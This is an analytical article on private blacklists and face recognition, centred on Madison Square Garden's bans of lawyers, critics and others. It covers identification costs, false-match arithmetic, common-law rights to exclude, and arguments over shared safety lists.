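# Private blacklists and automated identification: how companies and individuals identify and exclude their opponents, and what the law can do

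## What a private blacklist is and what it takes to run one

A private blacklist is a list of people whom its keeper, or others who consult it, will refuse, dismiss, exclude or expose. The keeper is a company, association or individual acting without state authority. A shop may keep a list of thieves, a landlord a list of tenants who stopped paying, and an employer a list of union organisers. USLegal's *Blacklist Law and Legal Definition* defines a blacklist broadly as a register of people who may not have some privilege, service or access. Dictionary.com's entry *blacklist* adds the industrial sense, a list that employers share privately to bar workers they distrust or workers "holding opinions considered undesirable".

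For most of their history, private blacklists were laborious to use because someone had to recognize the people on them. Face recognition can now do this at a door. In the best-known case, the New York arena Madison Square Garden has used it since 2022 to keep out lawyers whose firms are suing its owner. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can often work out who writes under a pseudonym.

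### Who goes on the list

A theatre manager might keep a blacklist at the box office. It could include a man who struck an usher, an accountant who has never complained about anything but whose colleague is suing the theatre over a fall on the stairs, and a newspaper reviewer who panned the last four productions.

The man is listed for dangerous conduct, and keeping him out protects the staff. The accountant is listed by association, and keeping her out only puts pressure on her colleague. The reviewer is an opponent, meaning someone listed for acting against the keeper or its cause (suing, criticising, organising, protesting) and not for dangerous conduct. Excluding the reviewer punishes a piece of writing and warns other writers. The lawyer Cort Malone draws a similar line when he calls the Madison Square Garden ban "punitive as opposed to protective" in *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and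 Entertainment Venues*.

The line between dangerous people and opponents is hard to apply in practice because whoever keeps the list writes the labels. Stanley (2018), in *A Looming Implication of Face Recognition*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a customer who quarrels with a rude or dishonest shop clerk and ends up on a list of troublemakers because the clerk is angry. The theatre could likewise list its reviewer as "aggressive" after one sharp exchange about a seat. Any rule that allows lists of dangerous people and forbids lists of opponents therefore needs some way to check why a person was really listed.

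### The four steps

Running a blacklist takes four steps: choosing the names, recognising the people when they appear, sharing the list, and imposing the consequence.

Compiling a private blacklist used to require someone to read what people had written. A theatre manager could keep up with the city's newspapers, but not with every unkind post on every forum. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) pointed out that a language model can learn from only a few samples to identify a given type of text with high accuracy, which could cut the cost of finding dissenters. The paper discussed this as a risk of mass surveillance and censorship, but the same kind of classifier would work just as well on theatre reviews.

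Automation saves the most in recognising people. Most face recognition software detects a face in an image, turns the face's features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares the template with stored ones to produce a similarity score, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

One-to-one verification compares a face with a single stored image to check a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. One-to-many identification compares a face with every face in a database to find out who the person is. The person does not have to claim an identity, and *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, notes that people caught on security cameras may not realise their image is being captured. The theatre needs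 one-to-many identification because the reviewer will not announce himself. Its database is a watchlist, the set of enrolled faces or names that triggers an alert.

Grother, Ngan and Watson's *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, describes a one-to-many search that returns a ranked list of candidates. The system counts the top candidate as a match, and issues an alert, only if the candidate's score passes a threshold. The system's owner sets that threshold. The scores are not probabilities, and different products use different scales. A low threshold catches more of the people on the blacklist but also produces more false matches, which are alerts that name the wrong person.

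False matches also increase as the list grows. As an invented example, suppose any comparison of two strangers has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A theatre with 1,000 visitors a night and 100 names on its watchlist makes 100,000 comparisons a night and would average one false match every ten nights. With 10,000 names, it would average ten a night. The National Academies add that some algorithms adjust their scores to keep the rate of false matches steady as the database grows, so the real increase may be smaller.

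Precision and recall describe how well any such system works. Precision is the share of its identifications that are right, and recall is the share of targets that it correctly identifies. If ten people on the list visit in a season and the system raises eight alerts, six of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Low recall is a problem for the manager, but low precision mostly affects strangers who happen to look like a critic.

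Some critics are known only by a username, so there is no face to scan. Linking a pseudonymous account to a real person, called deanonymisation, is part of the same step. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise what a person's posts revealed about their work, location and interests, then had an agent search the web for someone who matched, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. A skilled investigator would have used the same clues. The researchers argue that the models matter because they make the work cheap, even if they are no better at it.

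A list kept as a file is easy to share. Stanley reported in 2018 that shops were beginning to pool lists of accused shoplifters, which were not always accurate, with no formal process for the accused. He foresaw vendors selling databases of labour organisers to anti-union companies, and of corporate critics to the companies they criticise. Sharing makes a listing more harmful. A reviewer banned by one theatre can still review plays at others, but he loses his job if every theatre in the city bans him.

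Sharing a list also spreads its mistakes, and Stanley distinguishes two kinds. A person may be misidentified, when the camera system matches them to someone else, or misjudged, when their entry is false or unfair. Better software reduces misidentification, but it makes matters worse for people who have been misjudged, because they can no longer enter unnoticed.

At a physical door, imposing the consequence is the step that automation changes least. Somebody still has to stop the reviewer, refund his ticket and deal with the scene in the foyer. Online, the theatre can close his account. An employer can reject an applicant without doing anything, by leaving the application unanswered, and the applicant cannot tell why.

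### Cost as a protection

The difficulty of recognising people used to protect them. This protection is called practical obscurity, and it exists when information about someone is available but too hard to put together. The phrase became a legal standard in 1989, in a US Supreme Court case about "rap sheets", the FBI's compiled records of individuals' arrests and convictions. Journalists had asked for some, arguing in effect that each arrest was already public somewhere. The Court let the FBI refuse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the justices found a strong privacy interest in the compilation even though the separate items were open to the public in local systems. Hartzog and Selinger (2015) describe obscurity in economic terms, as a matter of the transaction costs of finding or understanding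 information.

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, developed this into a general theory. Laws and physical or technical obstacles both restrain conduct by making it less worthwhile. Passers-by cannot see into a closed bag, for example, so nobody has needed a statute against looking. Surden calls these obstacles latent structural constraints, "latent" because no one designed them and few people notice them until they disappear. A new technology can suddenly remove one, and the interest it protected is then exposed unless legislators step in.

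New technology can make surveillance far cheaper. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it cost US agents to follow a car for 28 days. Using five cars at once, to cover every route the target might take, cost $184,800, while a GPS tracker cost $240. These figures exclude equipment and count only the costs specific to one investigation, which is the right comparison for an agency deciding whether to follow one more person. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat the use of a new technique as a breach of a reasonable expectation of privacy when it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. Their rule interprets the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government but not a private theatre, so no constitutional limit of this kind applies when identification gets cheaper for a theatre.

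### The cost condition

The manager's decision about each name comes down to a comparison. A rational list-keeper adds a person when

B > L + I + E + pS

where B is the benefit to the keeper of excluding the person, L the cost of listing them, I the cost of identifying them when they appear, E the cost of enforcing the exclusion, p the chance of a penalty and S its size. The product pS is the expected penalty. That way of treating punishment, as a price multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, comes from the economic analysis of crime that Becker (1974) set out in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968.

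Here is the condition for the theatre's reviewer over one season. All the numbers are made up.

| | Usher with a sheet of photographs | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| L, listing | $10 | $10 |
| I, identifying | $500 | $1 |
| E, enforcing | $20 | $20 |
| pS, a 1% chance of a $2,000 penalty | $20 | $20 |
| Total cost | $550 | $51 |
| B, benefit to the theatre | $200 | $200 |
| Decision | Leave him off | Add him |

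In the first column the law hardly matters. It contributes $20 of the $550, and the manager would leave the reviewer alone even without it. In the second column the other costs come to $31, and the expected penalty, pS, is the only item that anyone outside the theatre can readily raise. It would have to reach $169 to keep the reviewer off the list. That would require a penalty S of $16,900 if the chance of a penalty stayed at 1%, or a chance of about 8.5% if S stayed at $2,000.

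The effect on the length of the list is even larger. Suppose the theatre has 100 critics, and the benefit of excluding them rises in even steps from $6 for the least troublesome to $600 for the most. At a cost of $550 each, the manager lists nine of them, and at $51 each he lists 92. The additions are minor critics with a few dozen readers, whom it was not previously worth paying an usher to look for.

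The $1 in the table assumes that the cameras are already there. A system has a fixed cost, which the keeper spreads over everyone on the list. Bankston and Soltani observe that in mass location tracking, the cost of following each person approaches zero as the number of targets grows. Once the theatre manager has bought cameras to spot violent patrons, such as the man who struck the usher, a purchase most people would defend, adding a critic costs only as much as uploading a photograph.

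The condition counts harm to the person excluded, or to a stranger who is falsely matched, only through pS. B covers whatever the keeper values, including spite, so an owner who would pay a million dollars to keep one enemy out of the building will also pay most penalties. The condition is therefore more useful for predicting how a list grows when costs fall than for predicting what a furious owner will do.

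### Where the law enters

A legal penalty can protect critics without also protecting violent patrons. The old difficulty of identifying people protected both equally, since the usher with the photographs was as likely to miss one as the other. Surden argues that structural constraints in general block harmless and useful conduct along with harmful conduct, and that a law replacing one can be narrower. In terms of the condition, legislators can set S high for listing a critic and leave it at zero for listing an assailant.

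Four bodies of law apply to different parts of private blacklisting. Biometric privacy statutes regulate collecting, using or sharing body measurements such as face templates, so they apply to a scan whatever its purpose. Public-access law limits whom a public accommodation, meaning a business open to the public, may turn away. Anti-retaliation law penalises harming someone because they used a legal right such as suing, organising or reporting wrongdoing. Anti-SLAPP law protects critics who tell the public about a list. It lets the target of a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to punish or silence public speech, end the case early and recover costs.

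How much any of them restrains a list-keeper depends on p as much as on S. A private right of action raises p because it lets the harmed person sue, not only an official. But people can sue only over a listing they know about. The reviewer finds out when the usher stops him at the door. A job applicant on an employers' list may just keep hearing nothing back, and as long as she doesn't know about the listing, p stays close to zero and even a very large S adds little to the expected penalty for listing her.

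## How Madison Square Garden identified and banned lawyers and critics

James Dolan runs Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which operates the Manhattan arena, Radio City Music Hall, the Beacon Theatre and other venues. He also controls the arena's basketball team, the Knicks, and its ice hockey team, the Rangers. The company has used face recognition at its New York venues since January 2018, according to Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023), a Georgetown University record of the dispute. The company has said that it mainly looks for security threats and for people who have previously broken its rules. Four years after introducing the technology, it also began using it to bar certain lawyers.

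### The policy and the letters

According to Malone, the company introduced a policy in June 2022 that barred lawyers from events at its venues while their firm was in litigation against it. The company set out its terms in an internal memo of 28 July 2022, which the New York State Bar Association attached to a report on the affair (NYSBA, 2023). In the memo, the company reserved the right to deny tickets and entry to the lawyers who represented its adversaries "and other attorneys at their law firms", whether or not those others had worked on the case.

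The company said it was worried that opposing lawyers at a game or concert might talk to its employees in breach of professional ethics rules, or gather evidence outside court-supervised procedure. Its legal department was to decide case by case whether to exclude a lawyer, after checking that doing so would not break any law against retaliating against litigants. The department would then write to the lawyers on the case and, where applicable, to their firm's managing partners. Excluded lawyers could claim a refund of the established price of their own ticket or of their whole party's tickets.

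Under this procedure, an associate might hear of the ban only if a partner passed the letter on. That may explain a disagreement that Flink (2023) reported for a neighbourhood news site in *Beacon Theatre Using Facial Recognition to Ban Lawyers*. The company said it had notified every affected lawyer, but several lawyers said they had not known about the ban.

The number of people affected is uncertain. In January 2023, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the company that the policy reportedly covered about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers. Noah Shachtman, a journalist who investigated the company for *Wired*, told the sports-media site Awful Announcing that, by one estimate, 1,500 people were banned at the peak. Both figures are rough, because the attorney general's office relied on press reports and Shachtman did not say whose estimate he meant.

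The photographs the company needed were already on the law firms' own websites. Malone describes software that can identify hundreds of lawyers from these profile pictures. Flink writes more cautiously that the company "apparently" scraped them (copied them automatically and in bulk).

Pollock Cohen's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed for two concertgoers, gives the fullest account of what happened at the door. It alleges that the company scanned the face of every person who entered, compared it with stored data on banned people, and shared the data with at least one outside vendor. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because the allegations did not amount to a breach of the city's biometric law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Beats Suit Over Facial ID System at Venues* (2024). The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true. Shachtman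 also told Awful Announcing that cameras on the metal detectors scan people while they queue, and that staff can then turn a recognised person away or have someone follow them inside.

### The lawyers turned away

Kelly Conlon, an associate at Davis, Saperstein & Solomon, took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to the Christmas show at Radio City on the weekend after Thanksgiving 2022. Guards identified her by name and firm and showed her that she was on an "attorney exclusion list", according to NYSBA. Her firm was suing a restaurant the company owned, but she had no part in the case. She waited outside in the rain while the girls watched the show. The company said it had written to her firm twice, on 28 October and 14 November, to say that it had banned all the firm's lawyers.

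Other lawyers had similar evenings that season, according to the concertgoers' complaint:

- In October 2022 security staff at a Garden concert demanded a lawyer's identification, told her that software had recognised her, and ejected her. She had not known of the ban and had no role in any case against the company.
- In November guards stopped Alexis Majano as he arrived at a Knicks game with friends. They asked whether he worked at Sahn Ward Braff Koblenz, a firm representing someone who had fallen from a skybox at the Garden, and put him out.
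- In January 2023 guards removed Benjamin Pinczewski, a 61-year-old injury and civil rights lawyer, after he had already passed through the metal detector. He was not working on any case against the company either.

Nicolette Landi's firm represented a woman who said she had hurt herself on the Garden's stairs. Landi lost a $376.83 ticket to a Mariah Carey concert in December. According to the Free Speech Project, every lawyer at her firm had received a letter announcing the ban.

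Larry Hutcher, who had held Knicks season tickets for nearly 50 years, represented ticket resellers who were suing Madison Square Garden. According to the concertgoers' complaint, he lost his seats fourteen days after he filed the case in September 2022. The ban also covered nearly 60 lawyers at his firm, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer can see Billy Joel but not Knicks at Madison Square Garden*. Hutcher sued to get his seats back, and Fortune's *Lawyer trolls Knicks for 'playoff droughts, postseason failures, and coaching musical chairs'* (2022) covered the case that October. In November a judge ordered the company to honour some of the firm's concert and theatre tickets. The company then wrote to every lawyer with a suit against it, saying that any tickets they obtained, including from resellers, were void. It told the ABA Journal that it was protecting itself against improper disclosure,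 and that lawyers could return once their litigation ended.

Alan Greenberg was a banned lawyer whose firm represented a hockey fan whom another fan had punched at a Rangers game. Flink reports that Greenberg grew a beard and wore a cap to evade the cameras when he went to see Jerry Seinfeld at the Beacon in December 2022, and got in. He thought the disguise might have worked, but the company said it had already taken him off the list because of a temporary court order. If so, his entry doesn't show whether the disguise could fool the software.

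In February 2023 the company exempted from the policy lawyers in cases against Tao Group Hospitality, its chain of about three dozen restaurants and clubs, which it was looking to sell. The exemption would probably have let Conlon in. The rest of the policy stayed in place, and in 2026 Shachtman said that many lawyers were still banned.

The company recently banned the lawyer John Scola, Shachtman said in a broadcast interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Shocking Secrets of MSG's Surveillance Machine* (2026). Scola represents John Przybyszewski, a New York police officer who was working a paid security shift at a boxing event in the Garden's Hulu Theater on 14 February 2025. Przybyszewski has sued the rapper Lil Tjay, the promoter Top Rank and the Garden over injuries he says he suffered in a disturbance, according to The Express Tribune's *Rapper Lil Tjay sued by NYPD officer over alleged MSG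 brawl* (2026). The ban came after the lawsuit and follows from the 2022 policy as written.

### Critics, officials and a fan

The lawyers were Madison Square Garden's opponents in court, and the company gave a reason for keeping them away from its staff, but that reason does not apply to the other people it reportedly singled out.

In January 2023 eight New York lawmakers wrote to the company demanding that it stop using face recognition to remove lawyers. One signatory, Assemblyman Tony Simone, soon lost an invitation to drop the ceremonial first puck at a Rangers game. The State Liquor Authority, which licenses the company's bars, began proceedings over the ban but dropped those charges in July 2026 (Kost, 2026, *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*). During the dispute Dolan held up a flyer on television with the phone number and email address of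 the agency's head. The two concertgoers also said in their complaint that the company had admitted to having a private investigator follow a liquor official for over 100 miles. The investigator then filmed the official's home.

Fans who criticise Dolan may also be put on the list. Silverman (2025), in *How MSG became Maximum Spy Garden under Knicks owner James Dolan*, writes that the arena threw out a fan over a "sell the team" T-shirt made years earlier. Cox (2026), in *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition*, says only that face recognition "potentially" played a part in barring the man who made a shirt criticising Dolan.

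More serious allegations came from inside the security department. Donald Ingrasselino, a former vice president there, sued the company in federal court on 25 September 2025 in a sixty-page complaint (Romano, 2025, *Lawsuit Questions Whether Fans Should Have to Sacrifice Privacy*). Ingrasselino says that the company turned on him when he asked for accommodations for a disability. He also says that his superiors ordered him to search the personal and financial records of Dolan's perceived enemies, including tax records and Social Security numbers, for information that could be used to pressure them. Silverman reports that the alleged targets included lawyers, fans, employees, vendors and the Liquor Authority. The privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2025) adds that they allegedly included people who had merely used foul language at events.

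The company called these allegations "baseless" and accused "predatory law firms" of using the press to extort payments. Ingrasselino has an interest in the outcome, and no court has yet tested his claims, but a document supports part of his account.

Ingrasselino alleges that the chief security officer, John Eversole, told staff to keep a transgender woman away from the Knicks players, in terms that denied her gender. To protect her privacy, Ingrasselino calls her Mia and *Wired* calls her Nina Richards. Shachtman obtained a surveillance report on her from a Pride Night at the Garden. It gives camera positions and times, and follows her second by second as she buys a drink and hot dogs, moves to a better seat and uses the bathroom. An employee told *Wired* that "she posed no threat", according to The Advocate, which also describes a dossier on her from a Knicks game on 10 January 2022. The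 tracking lasted two years, according to the news summary *Trans Woman Tracked for 2 Years at MSG*. Shachtman, who has not spoken to her, says that the company eventually banned her after some kind of legal dispute.

Richards fits neither of the categories discussed so far. By the employee's account she was not dangerous, and she does not seem to have sued or criticised anyone when the tracking began. If Ingrasselino is right, the security department put her on its list because of who she was. A law that protected only a company's opponents would not protect her, although discrimination law might.

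Dolan generally responds to such reports by saying that the system serves security. In a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that face recognition checks whether a visitor is on a list, which might include a terrorist. Shachtman gave Awful Announcing two reasons to doubt this. The New York police told *Wired* that they did not send the Garden any face recognition data, which an arena screening for terrorists might want. Security sources also said that the company had several times rebuffed attempts to add the FBI's most-wanted list, though a vendor later added some of those photographs. The police statement is stronger evidence, because the sources inside the company are anonymous. Neither point rules out that security is one of the system's purposes.

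Shachtman also describes staff working outside the company's premises. A former security officer says the company ordered him to gather intelligence among protesters in Midtown Manhattan. In another case, security staff took a 14-year-old's online post for a threat, and police visited the boy at home in Colorado. In a text message about the visit, a staff member expressed satisfaction that they had frightened him.

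### The June 2026 hack

Until June 2026, outsiders knew about the company's files mainly through lawsuits and leaks to reporters. Then the hacking group ShinyHunters published 45 gigabytes of them, including emails from customers and a list of celebrities, some labelled "Low Risk" or "High Risk". A spokesperson for the group said the intrusion took place on 5 June, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Publish Knicks and Madison Square Garden Data Online*. The group usually demands payment and publishes the data of those who refuse, and it published the Garden's within days of the Knicks' championship win.

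On 16 June a past visitor, Carlos Avalos, filed a class action accusing the company of negligence with visitors' data (Romano, 2026, *Data Breach Lawsuit Could Test Liability for Sports Venues Using Facial Recognition*). Avalos says the leak contained threat assessments and "biometric-driven" information on visitors (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Madison Square Garden Sued After ShinyHunters Data Leak News*). If the files included face templates, those visitors cannot replace them as they would a stolen password.

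*Wired* reported that one internal database held nearly 40,000 entries on prominent people in sport, politics and entertainment. The company says this was a customer relations tool unconnected to surveillance, and in July it sued the magazine, which stands by its reporting. This explanation is plausible for much of the material. Any arena that invites celebrities will keep notes on them, and 404 Media found fields in the files for a person's "claim to fame" and "cost of talent". The risk labels are harder to explain this way, though a host might also use them for guests who tend to cause embarrassment.

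Cox did find one file on critics, named "Facial Recognition Activists", in a folder named "Activists". It covers three people who had criticised the Garden's face scans in the press: Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, Albert Fox Cahn of S.T.O.P., and Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. For each, it lists their background, social media accounts, follower count and past remarks about the company, with contact details where the compiler could find them. The file's author is unknown, and the company did not respond to Cox.

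The file is dated 23 December 2022, the day after *The New York Times* published an article on the Garden's use of face recognition against its owner's enemies. The timing fits an innocent explanation, since a press office might well collect critics' statements during a week of bad publicity. Cox does not report that the company barred any of the three or added their photographs to its face recognition system. On this evidence, the file is a list of opponents that may never have become a blacklist. To make it one, the company would have needed only a photograph of each person, and all three appear in the news.

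### What a guard with a folder could not have done

Much of this conduct did not require face recognition. A clerk could have compiled the activists' file from the web in an afternoon. The company needed only a customer record to cancel Hutcher's season tickets, and a private detective followed the liquor official. The lawyers' names were just as easy to find, because the court papers in a suit against the company show which firm is acting, and the firm's website lists its lawyers.

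Guards would have struggled to recognise the lawyers at the door without software. In a hypothetical arena where 15,000 people enter through 30 gates in 90 minutes, the guard at each gate sees 500 of them and has about 11 seconds for each. A folder of 1,500 portraits, twenty to a page, would run to 75 pages. No guard could search it in 11 seconds, and few could memorise it. Software that compared every visitor with every portrait would make 22.5 million comparisons in the same 90 minutes. Greenberg, who lived near the Beacon, at first found the ban laughable because he could not see how anyone would enforce it.

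Checking the names on tickets would have caught only some of the lawyers, and the company could identify the rest only by their appearance. Hutcher told the ABA Journal that at least 75% of event tickets come from third-party sources, and Landi's ticket was a gift.

At the invented error rate of one in a million comparisons, those 22.5 million comparisons would also flag 22 or 23 strangers a night. Guards would clear up most of these false matches by questioning the visitors. Staff demanded the October lawyer's identification and asked Majano where he worked before ejecting them, so a wrongly flagged visitor might face no more than an awkward conversation. The lawyers named here were all correctly identified, but that is weak evidence about the error rate, because someone stopped by mistake and then let in has less reason to call a reporter. Shachtman saw one entry that looks plainly wrong,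 in which the system at the Sphere, Dolan's venue in Las Vegas, had given its highest threat priority to a girl of about eight or ten.

The software also made it easy to apply one list in several buildings. The company's letters covered five venues, one of them in Chicago, and Shachtman says the blacklist also applies at the Sphere. With paper folders, someone would have had to update the copy at each venue whenever a firm sued, settled or hired a lawyer. But because the records were digital, hackers could take 45 gigabytes without entering any of the buildings.

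Guards still had to find Conlon in a crowd of Girl Scouts, explain themselves and see her out, and the resulting publicity led the attorney general to get involved. Dealing with Richards cost even more, because an employee had to watch her. Following a harmless fan around an arena makes little commercial sense, which fits the earlier point that an owner's dislike can outweigh the cost.

Banned lawyers learned of the ban by letter or at the door, but the three activists found out about their file three and a half years after its date, and only because thieves had published it.

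## The case for an owner's right to choose whom to admit

Dolan defends the lawyer ban as something any owner may do. He told a New York television station that "if somebody sues you, that's confrontational" and "you don't have to welcome the person into your home" (Morris, 2023, *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision*). His argument rests on an old rule of property law. Other owners, and the companies that sell them door technology, add practical arguments about safety and customers' freedom to go elsewhere.

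### The common-law rule

The common law, made by judges case by case, lets most private owners refuse a customer without giving a reason. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, gave the classic statement of this rule in *Madden v. Queens County Jockey Club, Inc.* (1947). In 1945 the Aqueduct racetrack barred Coleman "Coley" Madden after mistaking him for "Owney" Madden, whom the gangster Frank Costello had named as his bookmaker in 1943. Coleman Madden sued, and a trial judge found that he had a good reputation and ordered the track to admit him. He lost on appeal, and the Court of Appeals unanimously sided with the track.

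The court explained that innkeepers and common carriers (businesses that transport the public) must serve everyone who asks, but that places of amusement had "an absolute power to serve whom they pleased". A New York civil rights statute limited that power by forbidding discrimination by race, creed, colour or national origin. Madden argued that the track's state licence made it a public enterprise. The court replied that, by this logic, every barber and dog owner with a licence would be an agent of the state. It also relied on an earlier decision that had let a theatre owner bar a critic. New York has since reversed that result by statute for theatres, but not for sport.

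The rule applies even to someone holding a ticket. In *People v. Licata* (1971), the same court held that a man who bought a ticket to Aqueduct after receiving a written ban had committed criminal trespass. Licata had received his notice in person, and it is less clear whether a letter to a managing partner would be sufficient notice to sixty associates.

The fullest judicial defence of the rule is a federal appeals court's decision in *Brooks v. Chicago Downs Association* (7th Cir. 1986). A partnership of horse-race gamblers had won about $600,000 on $60,000 of bets in April 1985. That July an Illinois track barred two of them as they tried to bet $250,000 on a single pool. The track maintained that it could turn a man away for wearing a green hat, and the court agreed. It reasoned that owners depend on the public's custom and so rarely exclude people without a reason, but do not want to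 have to prove that the reason is just. In the court's view, an owner who thinks a visitor is a mobster should be free to exclude him, even if he only looks like one.

The defence has some force, because a bar that had to justify every refusal in court would admit people whom its staff had good reason to fear but could not prove dangerous. The Seventh Circuit was nevertheless uneasy with its own result. It called the rule a "relic", conceded that the track had advertised to the public, and noted the New Jersey Supreme Court's concern that the American right to exclude without cause had developed as the segregation laws fell. It answered this concern by pointing out that legislators had since banned exclusion by race. The New Jersey court had ruled in 1982 that a casino could not bar a blackjack player for counting cards, though the Seventh Circuit read that decision as applying only to casinos.

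Legislatures can also change the rule. In *Madden* the Court of Appeals said that the owner's power lasts until a statute changes it. Forty years earlier, in *Western Turf Association v. Greenberg* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a California statute requiring places of amusement to admit ticket holders who were not drunk, rowdy or lewd. The common law therefore supports Dolan where no statute limits his power, but it gives legislatures no reason not to pass one.

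His comparison with a home is weaker still. The Garden, unlike a home, sells tickets to the public, and by Morris's account it has been exempt from city property tax for 40 years, an exemption worth about $43 million a year. After *Madden*, such a public benefit probably gives a banned visitor no legal claim, but it does give taxpayers a fair interest in whom the building turns away.

### The doorman comparison

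Dolan responds to complaints about the cameras by saying that recognising people is nothing new. In *James Dolan not backing down 'at all' on facial recognition software*, Chichester quotes him asking his interviewer whether she had recognised his face when he walked in. "Technology just makes you better at it," he said. He thought the real issue was the policy on lawyers.

He is right that the two questions are separate. A ban on lawyers would be just as fair or unfair if a doorman with a good memory enforced it, and the judges in *Madden* did not consider it important how the track had identified the man it excluded. People also make mistakes when they identify others, as Aqueduct did in 1945 without a computer. According to Khan (2023), in *NYC's Madison Square Garden expels so many critics using facial-recognition software*, the Garden says its system keeps images only of people it has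 already banned or whose past misconduct makes them a security risk. If so, an ordinary visitor's scan leaves no lasting record.

Being "better at it" matters more than Dolan allows. Guards could not have enforced the lawyer ban by eye, so for most of its history the "absolute power" to exclude was in practice a power to exclude a few people the guards recognized. Judges could state it broadly with little risk. Face recognition lets an owner use it against whole professions, and nobody in 1947 had to decide whether that was acceptable.

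Mistakes grow in the same way. Coley Madden had no remedy when a racetrack excluded him by mistake, and the Seventh Circuit thought this correct because an owner should not be liable for an honest error. Wronging one racegoer may be tolerable to preserve that freedom. But a system that flagged 22 strangers a night, as in the invented example of the arena, would flag about 8,000 in a year of nightly events, and any whom the guards wrongly turned away would, like Madden, have no remedy. The comparison with a doorman is sound for a neighbourhood bar that has barred a dozen people, but it mostly fails for an arena.

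### Opposing lawyers and their colleagues

In its 2022 memo, the Garden justified the ban with a more specific concern, that opposing lawyers might have improper contact with its staff. A lawyer suing over a fall on the stairs could learn a lot from a friendly usher, and the company might never find out.

The ban does little to prevent this, though. Ethics rules already forbid much of the contact, which is why the memo cited them, and a lawyer prepared to break them could send a friend with a ticket. The original policy was also far broader than the risk justified. Conlon's firm was suing a restaurant, and the ushers at Radio City presumably knew nothing about it. The 2023 exemption for lawyers in restaurant cases removed the worst of this excess.

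In public, Dolan relies less on the evidence-gathering argument than on an appeal to ordinary resentment. He asks whether a baker would serve a customer who bought bread, sued over it, and came back the next day for another loaf. Most people would sympathise with a baker who refused, because the customer himself had sued. To match the Garden's policy, the baker would also have to refuse the customer's lawyer and everyone else at the lawyer's firm.

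The most serious objection to the ban is that it "discriminates against lawyers for doing their jobs", as Sherry Levin Wallach said when she was president of the state bar association, according to *The Power of Exclusion*, an article from a New York University law journal. Most of the barred lawyers were not working on the cases that led to the ban. The ban also harms people who have never heard of it, because it discourages firms from representing them. Suppose a firm of 60 lawyers expects to make $5,000 from an injury claim against the arena, and each lawyer would pay $100 to keep attending games and concerts while the case lasts. Taking the case would cost the lawyers $6,000 in lost evenings, so a firm that counts that loss would decline it. If the ban covered only the two lawyers handling the claim, the loss would be $200, and the firm would take the case.

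Defenders of the ban can reply that lawyers in a firm share premises, files and often profits. Their own ethics rules also generally treat them as a unit, so a conflict of interest that disqualifies one lawyer from a case usually disqualifies the rest. An outsider cannot see who in the firm is helping whom. The exclusion is also temporary, since Dolan says the lawyers are "very much welcome" once the suit ends, and in the meantime they miss only nights out.

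The reply works better for partners than for associates, because a partner who takes a share of the fee has some stake in the lawsuit, while a salaried associate like Conlon usually neither chose the case nor profits from it. The rule on conflicts exists to protect clients' secrets and does not imply that everyone in the firm is responsible for a colleague's lawsuit. To find out who is involved, the company could check the court papers, which name the lawyers on a case, and ask the others to confirm in writing that they have no part in it. The reason the Garden gave would at most justify a ban on the lawyers who are suing it.

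### Shared lists and safety

The safety argument concerns a different group, people who have hurt someone or stolen something. Shops, including the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid and clients of the British firm Facewatch, have used face recognition against suspected thieves, and bars have pooled their lists of troublemakers. *Let's Clear a Few Things Up*, a statement by Patronscan, a Canadian company whose kiosks scan identity documents at bar doors, argues that without pooling, a man thrown out of one bar for violence can cross the street and start again at the next. Patronscan's "flag network" alerts the second bar when he presents his ID.

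Brian Aranda, director of operations at Badlands and Toad Hall, two gay bars in San Francisco's Castro district, gave KTVU two further reasons in *San Francisco Castro bars pause security technology after privacy backlash*. A dangerous patron whom one team of guards would recognize can return when a different team is working. Security cameras also sometimes record an assault by someone nobody can name, and the entrance records might let the police identify him. Both are real problems that a paper list does not solve well.

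The evidence that the system reduces violence is much thinner. *Two Castro Bars Decide to 'Pause' Use of Facial Scanning Tech* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a manager at The Mix, another Castro bar, as saying "We've had no bar fights, vandalism and theft is down". The claim comes from one of the vendor's customers, with no counts, stated period or comparison with other bars. The Mix adopted the system after a patron assaulted an employee, and a bar that buys security after a bad spell will often see things improve anyway. A period without fights could also be due to chance. If fights at a bar occur independently and average four a year, the bar has about a 37% chance of having none in any given three months.

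A better test is possible, because Badlands and Toad Hall stopped using the system in August 2026 while The Mix kept scanning IDs. Someone with the incident logs could compare how incidents changed at the first two bars and at The Mix, although three bars would have few incidents, so the comparison would need many months of data.

Turning away a violent customer can be dangerous even when staff know who he is, which limits what any list can do. Barmann describes a doorperson at Midnight Sun, across the street from The Mix, who recognised a violent man on sight. He allegedly assaulted her when she tried to refuse him entry.

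How well shared lists target dangerous people depends on who writes the entries. Patronscan says that 82% of its flags are visible only to the venue or ownership group that placed them, and that the rest typically follow serious incidents such as violent or sexual assaults. Shared flags last at most one year and single-venue flags at most five, and patrons can dispute a flag on the company's website. These limits are sensible, but the figures come from the vendor, and the venue decides whom to flag. The kiosks also have uses beyond safety. The Markup's *ID Scanners Can Change How Your Local Bar Treats You* (2024) describes a "value score" that businesses can use to identify lucrative customers.

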